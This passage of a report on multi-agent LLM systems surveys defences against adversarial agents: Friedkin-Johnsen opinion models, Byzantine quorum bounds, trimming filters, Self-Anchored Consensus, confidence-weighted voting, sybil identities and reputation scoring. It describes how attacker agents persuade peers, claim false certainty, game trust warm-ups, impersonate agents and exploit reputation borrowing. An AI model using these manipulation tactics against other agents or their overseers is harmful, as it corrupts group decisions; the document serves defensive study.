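| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 55% |

Three stubborn agents require much more anchoring than one, and a designer who does not know how many to expect has no obvious value of *a* to choose. But an anchored agent is a rough approximation of a steadfast one. It holds to its starting view whether or not it read the code properly, while a steadfast agent that looked at the faulty line would give up its error completely, so the table overstates the harm firmness does in such cases. The table may also overstate the protection firmness gives, because a steadfast agent considers arguments and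 a clever attacker could supply a misleading one.

### The model applied to language models

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found the pure averaging rule does not describe groups of language models well. The paper found that the Friedkin-Johnsen model does much better.

In Abedini and colleagues' version of the model, an agent may resist its peers by giving weight to its starting view and by giving extra weight to its view from the previous round. The second kind of resistance, inertia, slows an agent's changes of view but doesn't hold it to any particular one. If no honest agent gives any weight to its starting view, a single agent that never moves eventually brings everyone it is connected to, directly or through others, round to its answer, even if the honest agents have a lot of inertia. Abedini and colleagues suggest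 increasing inertia by instructing agents to think carefully before accepting a peer's claim, but this might only delay an attacker who has plenty of rounds.

The equations also show why an attacker gains from being persuasive as well as stubborn. A single agent that draws 30% of everyone's attention has the same effect on the others as the three stubborn agents in the table. Adding honest agents reduces an attacker's influence only if the attacker's share of their attention falls as the group grows.

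The experiments used six language models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B. Groups of four, six or eight agents, one of them an attacker, discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds. Half of the 200 questions tested common sense, and the others asked which software tool suited a request. Each agent first answered alone. In every later round it read messages from the agents connected to it and reported how likely it thought each option was. The experimenters gave the attacker a randomly chosen wrong answer and told it to keep defending it and rebutting the others. The attacker could send only ordinary messages, in turn, and could not alter another agent's instructions.

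Abedini and colleagues fitted the Friedkin-Johnsen equation to the probabilities that the agents had reported; the agents did not use it themselves. Depending on the model and the type of question, the equation accounted for between 85% and 98% of the variation. When fitted only to the rounds up to the seventh, it accounted for 77% to 97% of the variation in the last three. Those last rounds may be easier to predict than they seem, because views usually settle within ten rounds and may have little movement left. A good fit also can't show why an agent changed its view, because an agent that gave in to repetition could produce the same curve as one that found the attacker's arguments convincing.

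Abedini and colleagues measured the attacks on the questions that all the honest agents ended up answering correctly when no attacker was present. They added the attacker and counted how often an honest agent started with the right answer and finished with a wrong one.

The attack's success depended heavily on who could talk to whom. In groups of six where everyone read everyone's messages, it succeeded 33% of the time, averaged over all models and conditions. In a star network, where the outer agents communicate only with a central one, it succeeded 65% of the time when the attacker was at the centre and 24% when it was an outer agent. The model predicts this order. An outer agent that hears only the attacker, and weights its starting view and what it hears equally, settles halfway to the wrong answer, however many other outer agents there are. In the open group of ten, the same anchoring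 kept the honest agents to 0.09 of the way. Having one lead agent consult nine others is more dangerous than letting all ten read each other's messages.

### Three remedies

Abedini and colleagues derive three remedies from the equations: adding honest agents, making them firmer, and reducing their trust in the attacker. Increasing group size from four agents to eight generally reduced the attacker's success, but helped least when the attacker was at the centre of a star network.

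Prompts that made the honest agents firmer generally helped too. Making them more persuasive gave the most consistent gains, and making them both persuasive and stubborn gave the best results. The smallest model, Ministral-3-14B, stayed highly vulnerable under every prompt, apparently because it had trouble keeping to its assigned character. The measure of success counts only right answers that agents abandon, so it leaves out the drawback in the last column of the table, the mistakes that firm agents fail to correct. Abedini and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and warn that an honest but less competent agent could pull the group towards its own errors if it were stubborn enough.

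They prefer the third remedy, adjusting trust, because it can weaken the attacker without making every agent firmer. The system's owner mixes in questions whose answers are already known and scores each agent on the answer it gives before any discussion. The owner then attaches the score to that agent's messages and prompts the other agents to follow the most trusted answer instead of the most popular one.

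In one version, the owner scores each agent by squaring its accuracy on ten warm-up questions, so an agent with 80% correct gets 0.64, and then freezes the scores. In another, every agent starts at 0.5 and the owner updates the scores on a random fifth of the real questions. A third combines the warm-up and the random checks. Abedini and colleagues also tried an attacker that knew which questions were the warm-up and answered them correctly. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded for the five models on which they report this experiment.

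| Model | No trust scores | Warm-up only | Random checks only | Warm-up only, attacker games it | Warm-up and random checks, attacker games the warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49 | 21 | 35 | 78 | 36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 22 | 3 | 5 | 61 | 8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 19 | 2 | 2 | 83 | 35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9 | 2 | 2 | 95 | 15 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10 | 5 | 16 | 46 | 17 |

Warm-up scores reduced the simpler attacker's success rate for every model. Abedini and colleagues write that trust scores helped consistently. With random checks alone, however, the rate for MiniMax rose from 10% to 16%.

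An attacker that gamed the warm-up did far better than it would have with no defence. With GPT-OSS-120B, its success rate rose from 9% to 95%, presumably because the honest agents had been prompted to follow whoever had the best score. Adding random checks lowered the success rates, but the rates for three of the five models were still higher than with no trust scores.

An attacker that knows the warm-up questions in advance is a worst case, as Abedini and colleagues say. They also mention an attacker that cares about only a few decisions, none of which the test questions cover. Such an attacker could build a good record first, like the colluders that vote honestly for months. Trust scoring also requires a central owner with a supply of known answers, although the paper's original scenario is an open network with no central authority. A software project could write test questions from old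 changes whose flaws are now known, but it couldn't do this for a kind of flaw that nobody had yet found.

### Dissenters and saboteurs

In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, an honest agent that puts all its weight on its starting view follows the same equation as an attacker that refuses to move, so other agents that see only positions can't tell the two apart. When nine reviewers vote to withdraw the flawed login change and the tenth votes to keep it, the tenth might be a compromised agent blocking the correction, or a careful reviewer that has noticed a fault in the failing test. The main objection to steadfastness as a policy for groups with untrusted members is that a norm protecting honest dissenters from pressure also protects attackers.

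Defenders of steadfast agents can reply that the norm allows an agent to keep its position only when it has good reasons for it. Kelly holds that disagreement threatens a belief only if those who disagree have good reasons that the believer has failed to appreciate. The same standard can apply to the dissenter. The tenth reviewer must give a reason for keeping the change that the others can check, such as evidence that the test ran on the wrong version of the program. If the reason holds up, the nine should change their votes even though they outnumber the dissenter. If it fails, they can disregard the dissent without deciding whether the tenth reviewer is malicious or mistaken.

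This reply requires changing the voting protocol as well as how agents form opinions. Under a unanimity rule, the tenth vote blocks the withdrawal even after the other nine agents have seen that the vote has no sound basis. The project would need to discount a vote when the reason for it fails a check, and someone would have to run the check and judge the result. If the group decides by majority whether a reason has failed, an attacker that controls the majority can also dismiss an honest dissenter's reason. A test that any agent can rerun is safer because its result does not depend on how many agents accept it.

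Checks also take time, and an attacker can raise a new objection whenever an old one fails. A limit on objections would stop this, but it might also stop an honest reviewer from correcting a poor first explanation. Some honest objections can't be tested quickly. A reviewer that thinks a design will cause trouble in a year may be correct, but the other agents can only judge its argument, and a saboteur could write a similar one.

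## The case for filtering peers by fault-tolerant rules

Engineers who build systems out of unreliable machines assume that up to f of the n members may behave as badly as possible. They choose a voting or averaging rule that limits what any f members can do, without trying to work out which members are bad. Nobody has to estimate the chance of collusion or judge whether a dissenter's reason is sound. The guarantee holds whether the bad agents vote as a bloc, plant decoys or spend months building a good record. But the designer has to know an upper limit on the number of bad members, and there is none where outsiders can join under as many names as they like.

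### How large a quorum must be

Suppose that a decision counts once q of the n agents support it. The Byzantine agents may refuse to vote or oppose everything, so the group can be sure of deciding only if the honest agents can form a quorum by themselves. There may be as few as n − f of them, so

q ≤ n − f

Byzantine agents may also tell some colleagues that they approve and others that they reject. If each agent keeps its own count, one part of the group could see q approvals while another sees q rejections, and the two parts would act on opposite decisions. Any two sets of q agents from the same group have at least 2q − n members in common. If all the shared members were Byzantine, they could have voted both ways. If there are more than f of them, at least one is honest and voted only once, so the conflict cannot arise. This requires

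2q − n ≥ f + 1

The largest quorum that still prevents blocking is n − f. Substituting it into the inequality for conflicts gives 2(n − f) − n ≥ f + 1, which simplifies to

n ≥ 3f + 1

A group can therefore withstand Byzantine agents only if they make up less than a third of it. In *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, Castro and Liskov (1999) turned this kind of reasoning into an algorithm that keeps several copies of a computer service consistent even if some are Byzantine, and is fast enough for everyday use.

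Ten reviewers, three of them attackers, meet the bound exactly with a quorum of seven. The seven honest reviewers can decide without the attackers, and any two sets of seven share at least four members, one more than the number of attackers. The table applies the two inequalities to other quorums.

| Quorum among ten agents | Most Byzantine agents that still cannot block | Most Byzantine agents that still cannot cause conflicting decisions |
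|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 | 5 |
| 9 | 1 | 7 |
| 10 | 0 | 9 |

The bottom row is the unanimity rule that let one compromised reviewer keep the flawed login code in place.

The condition on overlaps also prevents attackers within the limit from using a staged majority to pass anything that most honest agents vote against. With a quorum of seven and three attackers, every decision needs votes from at least four of the seven honest reviewers. In general, if 2q − n is at least f + 1, then q − f is more than half of n − f.

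In the review of the login change, this protection works as long as nobody switches sides. The attacker's three votes and the three mistaken ones make only six approvals, which is too few, but the four rejections are also too few, so the group decides nothing. The condition q ≤ n − f guarantees a decision only if the honest agents all vote the same way. Copies of a computer service vote the same way because they run the same program on the same requests. Reviewers that disagree about a piece of code need another way to reach agreement, and the attackers can take part in that too.

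### Signatures and timing

The bound depends on what agents can prove to each other and how long messages take. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) states it for a group in which every agent can message every other, messages arrive reliably and on schedule, and each receiver knows who sent each message.

Agreement can fail with as few as three generals if one is a traitor. Suppose a commander orders one lieutenant to attack, but the other lieutenant says the commander told him to retreat. The first lieutenant can't tell whether the commander sent conflicting orders or the other lieutenant is lying. Lamport and colleagues proved that with unsigned messages like these, more than two thirds of the generals must be loyal to guarantee agreement.

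Signatures remove the ambiguity. If every order carries a signature that nobody can forge and anyone can check, the second lieutenant cannot misreport it, and the lieutenants can catch a commander who signs two different orders by comparing them. The loyal generals can then agree on a plan however many traitors there are.

That result assumes a known limit on how long messages take. Without one, an agent has to act once it has n − f replies, because the other f may never come. But the missing agents may be honest and slow, in which case all f Byzantine agents are among those that replied. For the honest replies to outnumber the Byzantine ones, n − 2f must be greater than f, so n must again be at least 3f + 1, with or without signatures. In Castro and Liskov's system, slow messages can delay a decision but can't produce two conflicting ones, so its liveness depends on timing but its safety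 does not.

A software project can avoid much of this by collecting the votes on one trusted server that shows everyone the same tally. The attackers then cannot vote both ways, and 2f + 1 agents are enough to rule out conflicting decisions. If the project also wants most honest agents to support every decision, it still needs 3f + 1 agents.

### Trimming extreme values

Quorums suit votes on a fixed proposal, while trimming gives equivalent protection for ratings and other numbers. In *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1986), Danny Dolev, Nancy Lynch and colleagues had each agent discard the f highest and f lowest values before computing its next one. In 2013, Heath LeBlanc and colleagues developed a version for networks where agents hear only from their neighbours. If any honest agent may have at most F Byzantine neighbours, each agent drops up to F of the highest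 values it receives above its own and up to F of the lowest below, then averages the rest with its own value.

With this trimming, Byzantine agents can never pull an honest agent outside the range of the honest agents' own ratings. If a value above the agent's own survives, the agent must have dropped F others that were at least as high. At least one of these F + 1 values came from an honest agent, so the surviving value cannot be higher than the highest honest one. The same argument applies to low values.

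In the earlier example, nine reviewers that correctly rated the login change at 0 moved towards 1 because a single stubborn agent kept its rating at 1. With F = 1, the nine reviewers drop that agent's rating in every round and stay at 0.

Attackers do better when some honest agents are already wrong. Suppose four honest reviewers start at 0 and three at 1, with F = 3. Without attackers, the four would ignore the three, the three would drift downwards, and all seven would end up at 0. But if three attackers always copy the mistaken reviewers' current rating, the careful reviewers can drop only three of the six high ratings, and the whole group settles at 0.75. Plain averaging with three attackers that stayed at 1 would have brought everyone to 1, so trimming reduces the damage, but the group still concludes that the change is probably safe. Trimming worked as designed, because 0.75 lies between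 the lowest and highest honest starting ratings, 0 and 1.

Anand and Pappas tested Dolev and colleagues' filter on language models in the number game, with fifteen honest agents running a small Llama model and a growing number of attackers. With the filter, the honest agents ended on the same number in nearly every run. When the filter assumed six attackers but there were none, two or four, they agreed in all ten runs in each case. This is useful because a designer is more likely to know the maximum number of attackers than the exact number. However, these attackers did not know about the filter and pushed towards the ends of the range, where it removes values automatically. Anand and Pappas warn that an attacker proposing numbers inside the honest range could get past it. The honest agents also had no reason to prefer one number to another, so the experiment could not show whether the filter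 leads to right answers.

Trimming can easily lead honest agents away from the correct answer. Suppose nine honest reviewers miss the flaw and rate the change at 1, while the tenth runs a test and rates it at 0. With F = 1, the nine drop the only correct rating and stay at 1. The tenth drops one of the nine high ratings and averages the other eight with its own, which moves it to 0.89 after one round and 0.99 after two. Plain averaging would have left everyone at 0.9, which at least slightly reflects the tenth reviewer's warning. Trimming removes a lone correct report as readily as a lone false one, because the rule uses only the numbers and both are equally far from the rest.

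### Networks that survive trimming

Trimming can also cut honest agents off from each other. For example, suppose there are two teams of five reviewers, one starting with ratings of 0 and the other with ratings of 1. Each reviewer hears from its four teammates and one member of the other team. With F = 1, every reviewer drops the only rating from outside its team, so the two teams never agree, even though all ten reviewers are honest.

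LeBlanc and colleagues introduced a measure of how well a network resists such splits. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-empty, non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside that group. The two teams fail this test for r = 2 because nobody has more than one neighbour on the other team. If everyone talks to everyone, the largest r is half the number of agents, rounded up, so a group of ten is 5-robust.

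If every agent ignores k of its neighbours, an r-robust network remains at least (r − k)-robust. A network must be 1-robust to stay connected, so if each agent is expected to drop F neighbours, the network should start out (F + 1)-robust. The rule that trims both ends can drop 2F neighbours, so by the same reasoning it needs a (2F + 1)-robust network. Each extra link increases the computation for language models, because it adds text that an agent has to read in every round.

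### Self-Anchored Consensus

An agent can sort ratings from lowest to highest, but it can't sort ten written explanations in the same way. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, have each agent supply the missing numbers itself. Their method, Self-Anchored Consensus, begins with each agent answering the question alone and scoring its own answer from 0 (clearly incorrect) to 1 (clearly correct). In every round, each agent then does the following:

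1. It sends its current answer to its neighbours.
2. It scores each answer it receives. The prompt tells it to solve the problem independently, compare the results and output a single number.
3. It picks out the answers that scored lower than its own and drops up to F of them, starting with the lowest.
4. It reads the remaining answers with their scores and writes a new answer. The prompt tells it to prefer high-scoring answers, but to keep its own if it believes that it is correct.

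The agent also scores its new answer and uses that score as the standard for the next round. Lee and colleagues ran six rounds, which requires 91 model calls per question with seven agents.

Unlike trimming, this procedure never drops an answer for being unusual. If one reviewer out of ten has found the token flaw, the others will keep its message as long as they recognise on inspection that it is right. But a reviewer that is sure of its own mistake may give the correct warning a low score and drop it. Lee and colleagues name this as a key way the method can fail, since an overconfident agent can stay wrong even when its neighbours are reliable.

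They prove two properties for (F + 1)-robust networks in which no agent has more than F unreliable neighbours. The first is that a reliable agent keeps only answers that it scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from any reliable agent. This follows from the counting argument behind trimming, but it guarantees a minimum score rather than a minimum quality. If a reviewer scores a reliable agent's correct but badly written warning at 0.2, a polished falsehood that it scores at 0.9 is well above the minimum.

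The second property is that after every agent has dropped up to F neighbours, at least one agent's messages can still reach everyone else, directly or through others. The group therefore does not split into isolated parts, as the two teams did. But that agent may be dishonest, and the others may not believe its messages. Neither property guarantees that the agents will reach the right answer, or even the same one.

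### Confidence-weighted voting

Lee and colleagues compared their method with CP-WBFT (confidence probe-based weighted Byzantine fault tolerance), which gives more confident agents more influence. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems*, designed CP-WBFT after finding that groups of language models resisted wrong answers better than simple programs did. They measure confidence either by asking the agent for a number between 0 and 1 along with its answer, or by training a small classifier on the model's internal activity to predict whether the answer is right.

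Each agent then adopts the answer of any neighbour that is more confident than it is. Finally, the group takes the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, using the number of supporters only to break ties. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, six agents answer 18 with a confidence of 0.005 and one answers 6 with a confidence of 0.656. The group chooses 6, the correct answer, which a trimming rule would have discarded.

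With the classifier, fully connected groups of seven reached 100% accuracy even though six of the seven agents were labeled Byzantine. Zheng and colleagues say this far exceeds the classical limit of one third, but that limit concerns the worst that f agents could do. Their Byzantine agents were weaker models that tried to answer correctly and whose confidence the system measured truthfully. In this report's terms, they were honest agents that were often mistaken, so the result does not contradict the limit. The researchers also used only ten questions per task, chosen because strong models got them right and weak ones got them wrong.

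Asking agents for their confidence worked less well than using the classifier. On the safety questions, which tested whether agents responded appropriately to requests, asking for confidence lowered average accuracy in three of the seven arrangements. In a star network with a weak model at the centre, accuracy fell from 17% to 4%.

An attacker can exploit stated confidence by claiming to be certain. Lee and colleagues tested this with seven agents: four running a stronger model, two running a weaker one, and one adversary that always reported a confidence of 1.0. They set F to 3, counting the two weaker agents as unreliable along with the adversary. The agents answered 100 mathematics problems and 30 commonsense questions. The table shows accuracy before and after six rounds in which all the agents could talk to each other.

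| Questions | Method | Strong honest agents | Weak honest agents | All seven agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | CP-WBFT | 81% → 50% | 23% → 49% | 52.7% → 42.3% |
| Mathematics | Self-Anchored Consensus | 81% → 78% | 26% → 34% | 53.7% → 54.1% |
| Commonsense | CP-WBFT | 85% → 17% | 72% → 17% | 69.0% → 14.3% |
| Commonsense | Self-Anchored Consensus | 83% → 82% | 77% → 80% | 69.5% → 69.5% |

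The last column includes the adversary, which is always wrong, so its values could not go above 86%. Under CP-WBFT, any agent that was less than fully certain adopted the adversary's answer, which explains the collapse on the commonsense questions.

Self-Anchored Consensus prevented the collapse, but it hardly raised the group's accuracy. On the mathematics problems, a majority vote of the honest agents after six rounds was right 78% of the time, while a strong agent working alone was right about 81%. With smaller open models and a full set of 500 mathematics problems, the honest majority beat the strong agents' starting accuracy, 75% to 68%.

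A newer model did not remove the danger. Lee and colleagues had four agents running GPT-5.6 Sol discuss a set of competition mathematics problems with three adversaries. The four agents had answered every question correctly when working alone. After the discussion, their accuracy was 93% with Self-Anchored Consensus and 10% with CP-WBFT.

In all these tests, the adversary sent a weak model's answer to a different question, which an agent that solves the problem itself should easily reject. This was enough to show that an agent's claims about its own reliability are a bad basis for trust, but it tested the scoring step of Self-Anchored Consensus much less rigorously than a plausible argument would have.

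### Separate workers and evaluators

Another design uses separate agents to answer a question and to judge the answers. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, object to systems in which a leader proposes an answer and the others vote on it. A series of malicious leaders can waste many rounds, and a mediocre proposal can gather a quorum while a better answer is never considered. In Jo and Park's system, DecentLLMs, the workers answer in parallel without reading each other's work, so they cannot sway each other. A second group, the evaluators, scores every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, including factual accuracy and logical consistency.

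The system combines the scores by treating each evaluator's five marks for an answer as a point in five-dimensional space and finding the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the others. As long as most evaluators are honest, a few extreme marks have only a limited effect on the geometric median, whereas an attacker could use them to shift an average by any amount. The system then selects the answer with the best combined score. DecentLLMs needs only an honest majority in each group, instead of two thirds, because Jo and Park assume signed messages and a known limit on delays. It also uses a broadcasting method that prevents an agent from sending different answers or scores to different peers.

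DecentLLMs answered 71 of 100 difficult multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 64 for a system with a two-thirds quorum and 50 for one with a simple majority. But Jo and Park did not run the two rival systems. They estimated those scores by assuming that the leader's accepted proposal would rank about a third of the way and halfway down the list of answers, respectively. A quorum system that happened to have a better leader would score higher.

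Jo and Park also report one question in detail, with ten workers and nine evaluators, one of which was Byzantine. The system chose a correct answer with a combined score of 88.2, but a wrong answer came fourth with 83.0, ahead of two correct ones. Five of the eight honest evaluators gave the wrong answer at least 82 out of 100, and two gave it full marks. The geometric median could not correct this, because it keeps the combined score close to the honest majority's scores, and most honest evaluators scored the answer too generously. Jo and Park acknowledge that the evaluators' scoring needs to become more reliable.

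Jo and Park tested eight honest evaluators alongside increasing numbers of Byzantine ones. The system withstood six Byzantine evaluators, but with seven it chose the Byzantine worker's answer. The Byzantine workers in these experiments inserted advertisements and altered numbers, so honest evaluators could easily give their answers low scores. Jo and Park note that a Byzantine answer with higher scores would be harder to exclude if the honest evaluators disagreed widely.

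### When honest agents change sides

All these rules treat f as fixed, but among language models it can grow during the discussion. A persuasive message from a faulty neighbour does not make a machine running a fixed program faulty, but a language-model reviewer may believe the attacker's explanation of why the token check is unnecessary and vote as the attacker wants from then on. The reviewer is still honest, but its vote now counts on the attacker's side in the quorum calculation.

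In the review of the login change, the project satisfies n ≥ 3f + 1 and uses the right quorum, but the attacker needs to persuade only one more honest reviewer. An attacker with a single agent could also succeed if persuasion spreads. If each agent on its side persuades one more per round, that side grows to two agents after one round, four after two and eight after three. It exceeds the limit of three in the second round and has more than the seven votes it needs by the third. The rule against conflicting decisions still holds, because a persuaded agent votes only once, but the group agrees on the wrong answer.

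In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) placed one persuasive insider in a debate among four agents, a proportion within the classical bound. A trimming rule, CP-WBFT and Self-Anchored Consensus each restored less than half of the accuracy lost to the attack.

Classical systems have a remedy for faults that accumulate. Castro and Liskov's *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* describes a system that restarts each machine from a clean state at regular intervals, so that the limit on f applies to each interval rather than to the system's whole lifetime. A project could similarly replace each reviewer with a fresh copy that has not read the discussion, which would clear out planted instructions or a corrupted memory. But if the fresh copy then reads the same messages, the argument that persuaded its predecessor will probably persuade it too.

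Collecting all the votes before agents can read each other's prevents persuasion from increasing f, the number of faulty agents. DecentLLMs does this by keeping its workers apart. But it also prevents the three reviewers that missed the flaw from learning about it, so the login vote would stay at six to four and the change would neither pass nor fail.

### Faults that occur together

The limit on f is only useful if many members are unlikely to fail at once. Suppose each of ten reviewers has a 10% chance of missing a particular flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that more than three miss it is about 1.3%. If all ten are copies of one model with the same blind spot, they all miss it or all catch it, so the chance of exceeding the limit is 10%. For real copies, the chance would probably be somewhere in between, since their answers vary a little from run to run.

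Engineers faced this problem long before language models, since a bug in a program affects every machine that runs it. One response is N-version programming, in which separate teams write their own versions of the same program, so that no single bug affects more than a third of the machines. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), a review on the computer scientist Murat Demirbas's blog of Castro and Liskov's work of the same name, cautions that the method is difficult and does not always work, because programmers tend to make similar mistakes in tricky places.

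A project could apply the same idea by running its ten reviewers on at least four models, with no more than three reviewers on any one model. A blind spot in one model would then affect at most three reviewers, which is within the limit. But if it affected all three, a single attacker among the other reviewers would take the group over the limit. The calculation also assumes that different models have different blind spots. Jo and Park's eight honest evaluators ran on models from four companies, and the five that gave the wrong answer high marks included at least one from each company.

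## The case for counting independent sources instead of agents

A quorum gives ten agents ten votes, whether each ran its own test or they all read the same page. The remaining approach is to count the independent sources behind the votes. If eight reviewers approve the login change because they read the same outdated documentation, an agent that counts sources treats their approvals as one piece of evidence, and two reviewers that each ran a test can outweigh it. The same rule applies to staged majorities, where additional agents add no weight unless they bring additional evidence, so nobody has to set an upper limit on the number of bad agents. But an agent that counts sources has to know who is speaking and what each report is based on, and an attacker can interfere with both.

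### Proving that two agents are distinct

A machine that encounters an unfamiliar identity on a network can check with a trusted authority, test the identity directly, or rely on identities it has already accepted. Douceur examines the case with no trusted authority.

Two identities can prove that they belong to different parties only by doing something one party could not do alone. A project might ask every would-be reviewer to solve a computational puzzle within a minute, or to store a large amount of unique data. But the least powerful honest machine must be able to pass the test, so an attacker with a hundred times that machine's resources can pass as a hundred reviewers. The project also has to test everyone at the same moment. Otherwise the attacker can use the same machine to solve the puzzle under any number of names, one after another.

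Recommendations from existing members have similar weaknesses. If the project admits any newcomer that three accepted reviewers vouch for, an attacker that controls three reviewers can admit as many more as it likes. Even an attacker with one weak machine can gain several identities if members test newcomers at different times. It passes three members' tests under one name and the next three members' tests under another, so nine honest members would give it three identities, each with enough recommendations.

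Without an authority, a system could keep fake identities out only if all parties had nearly the same resources and everyone tested every identity at the same time. If members could vouch for newcomers, each newcomer would also need more vouchers than there are faulty parties. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for a large network. They matter less to a project that starts all its own agents, since the project is then the authority. An open project could still use puzzles to make fake identities harder to create, which may be enough if an attacker has little to gain.

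The authority need not be formal. Some networks identify machines by their internet addresses or by keys built into the hardware, so they rely on whoever issues those. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that certification works only if the authority gives each party exactly one identity, and that Douceur gives no way to ensure this.

### Registering agents to an owner

Recent proposals try to supply such an authority by tying each agent to a registered owner. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which the owner first proves that they are a real person and opens an identity record on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that is very hard to alter. Each agent gets its own record, linked to the owner's. The agent checks the biometric data of anyone who tries to operate it, so that only the owner can activate it. When it deals with a stranger,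 it supplies a cryptographic proof that it is running exactly the program registered for it. Lin and colleagues add this proof because an ordinary digital key shows only that someone possesses the key, not who is operating the agent or what code it runs.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a four-layer framework that certifies the model and code behind an agent, its pattern of performance over time, the cryptographic key it controls, and the person who authorised it to act. The authorisation has a time limit, and the owner can't later deny having given it. The performance layer is meant to catch an owner who registers one model and secretly swaps in another.

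Both schemes let an agent prove that it is the registered one, but a single owner may have many registered agents. Ramil and colleagues list a swarm of individually valid agents among the threats they address, and say they prove resistance to such attacks under stated assumptions. A project could more simply count owners instead of agents, which the public links in Lin and colleagues' scheme would make easy. Ten approvals from one owner's agents would then count as one. But a company running several agents with different models and tools would also get only one vote.

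Counting owners also shifts the sybil problem from agents to owners. Ramil and colleagues let people keep using their existing login systems, so someone with five accounts might appear as five owners. Checking that owners are real people makes this harder, but an attacker can still pay real people to register agents.

Registration also cannot guarantee that a valid agent stays trustworthy. If a certified reviewer obeys instructions planted in a code comment, it still has the same owner and runs the same program, so those checks still pass. A record of its past performance might reveal a lasting change, but is unlikely to reveal one bad vote among hundreds. Registration does provide someone to hold responsible afterwards, which is a central aim of both schemes and might deter some attackers.

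### Agents known only by their position

Many current systems do not check credentials between agents. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* that common frameworks identify an agent only by its position in the workflow. When the system calls the third reviewer, it accepts whichever process answers as that reviewer.

They examined 147 recorded runs from two benchmarks, one for general assistant tasks and one for software repairs, and found this weakness in 77 of them. In 45 runs, agents repeated a tool call after an error, and nothing checked that the second call reached the same place as the first. None of these runs involved an attacker, so they show only an opening that an impostor could use.

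Bappy and colleagues built a ten-agent pipeline and replaced some of its agents with hostile ones to see what an impostor could do. They ran it with GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5. The other agents accepted an impostor's message and passed it on 76% to 78% of the time, depending on the model. This attack harmed final answers less than the study's other attacks did, because agents that reviewed the work caught some of the false messages.

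This weakness affects closed projects too, because a stranger might answer in place of a reviewer that has crashed. Giving each agent a secret key and checking it on every message would prevent this unless someone stole a key.

### Reputation scores

A group that cannot verify who owns each agent might instead trust agents according to their records. But an agent with a bad record can return under a new name, and one party can use many names to build up a good record. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) cites a 2005 proof by Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman that no reputation rule can be immune to sybil identities if it treats all identities symmetrically. The proof does not cover rules that trust certain identities from the start, but someone has to choose those identities.

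Xia and Wang study an attack that needs no fake identities. They consider a platform that scores each agent separately on each skill, because an agent that is good at one task may be useless at another. Most agents have a short record on any given skill, so the platform also borrows from their records on related skills. If an agent has *n* results on the skill in question with an average of *o*, and *B* results on a related skill with an average of *f*, its score is

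(*n* × *o* + *β* × *B* × *f*) / (*n* + *β* × *B*)

where *β* sets how much a related result counts. For an agent that has never tried the skill, *n* is zero, *β* and *B* cancel out, and the score is simply *f*. A single perfect result on the related skill therefore earns a perfect score on a skill that the agent may not have.

Xia and Wang tried this on the public test records of 14 agents on tasks in various mobile apps. They added an attacker with perfect results in a note-taking app and no ability with the phone app. The platform began sending the attacker tasks in the phone app, and the gap in competence between the best available agent and the one chosen rose from 0 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack worked just as well when the attacker divided its results among up to six identities. In a software project, a good record on correcting documentation might similarly earn an agent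 trust on login security.

Limiting *B* or lowering *β* does not help, because they cancel. Refusing to borrow for agents with no direct record does help, and it reduced the gap to zero in the experiment. An attacker can get around this rule by attempting the skill and failing. With *β* at 0.1, the value used in the experiment, one failed attempt and 24 perfect results on the related skill give a score of 0.71, and 100 perfect results give 0.91. The attack takes more work under this rule but is still possible, as Xia and Wang acknowledge.

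These agents' results were genuine in the sense that software had checked each one. The attacker succeeded because the platform treated good evidence about one question as evidence about a different question.

### When many opinions count as one

Even if the project solves all these problems and confirms that its ten reviewers belong to ten unconnected parties, the reviewers might all have read the same outdated page.

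Elga and Kelly, who disagree about much else, both accept that agreement among many agents is weak evidence unless the agents are independent. But the philosopher Jennifer Lackey has argued that it is hard to say what kind of dependence matters. Two reviewers that learned of a test from the same colleague are dependent in one sense, though one may have repeated what it heard while the other reran the test.

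In *Belief dependence*, Barnett (2019) suggests considering whether we should have expected the thinkers to agree. If two people, or twenty, were certain in advance to reach the same conclusion, their shared belief is no stronger evidence than one of them believing it. Ten copies of a model that always give the same output for the same input would be an example.

When a second reviewer was likely but not certain to agree with the first, its agreement is stronger evidence than a copy's but weaker than an independent reviewer's. Suppose that the first reviewer is right 70% of the time, and the second repeats its verdict unless it finds a mistake. The second reviewer finds 40% of the first one's mistakes and never objects to a correct verdict, so it always agrees when the first is right and agrees 60% of the time when the first is wrong. Its agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the verdict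 is right by 1/0.6, or about 1.7, and raises confidence from 70% to 80%. Agreement from an independent reviewer as accurate as the first would raise confidence to 84%, and agreement from a copy would leave it at 70%.

An agent that counts sources therefore needs to know whether others who relied on a shared source would have noticed if it was wrong. If so, their agreement can still add evidence.

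### Jurors who share the evidence

According to the group reliability effect, which Elga takes from Condorcet, a large enough group of competent voters is almost certain to be right if they judge independently. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that real juries rarely meet this condition. Jurors see the evidence presented in court rather than the crime itself, so whether the defendant is guilty affects their votes only through that evidence.

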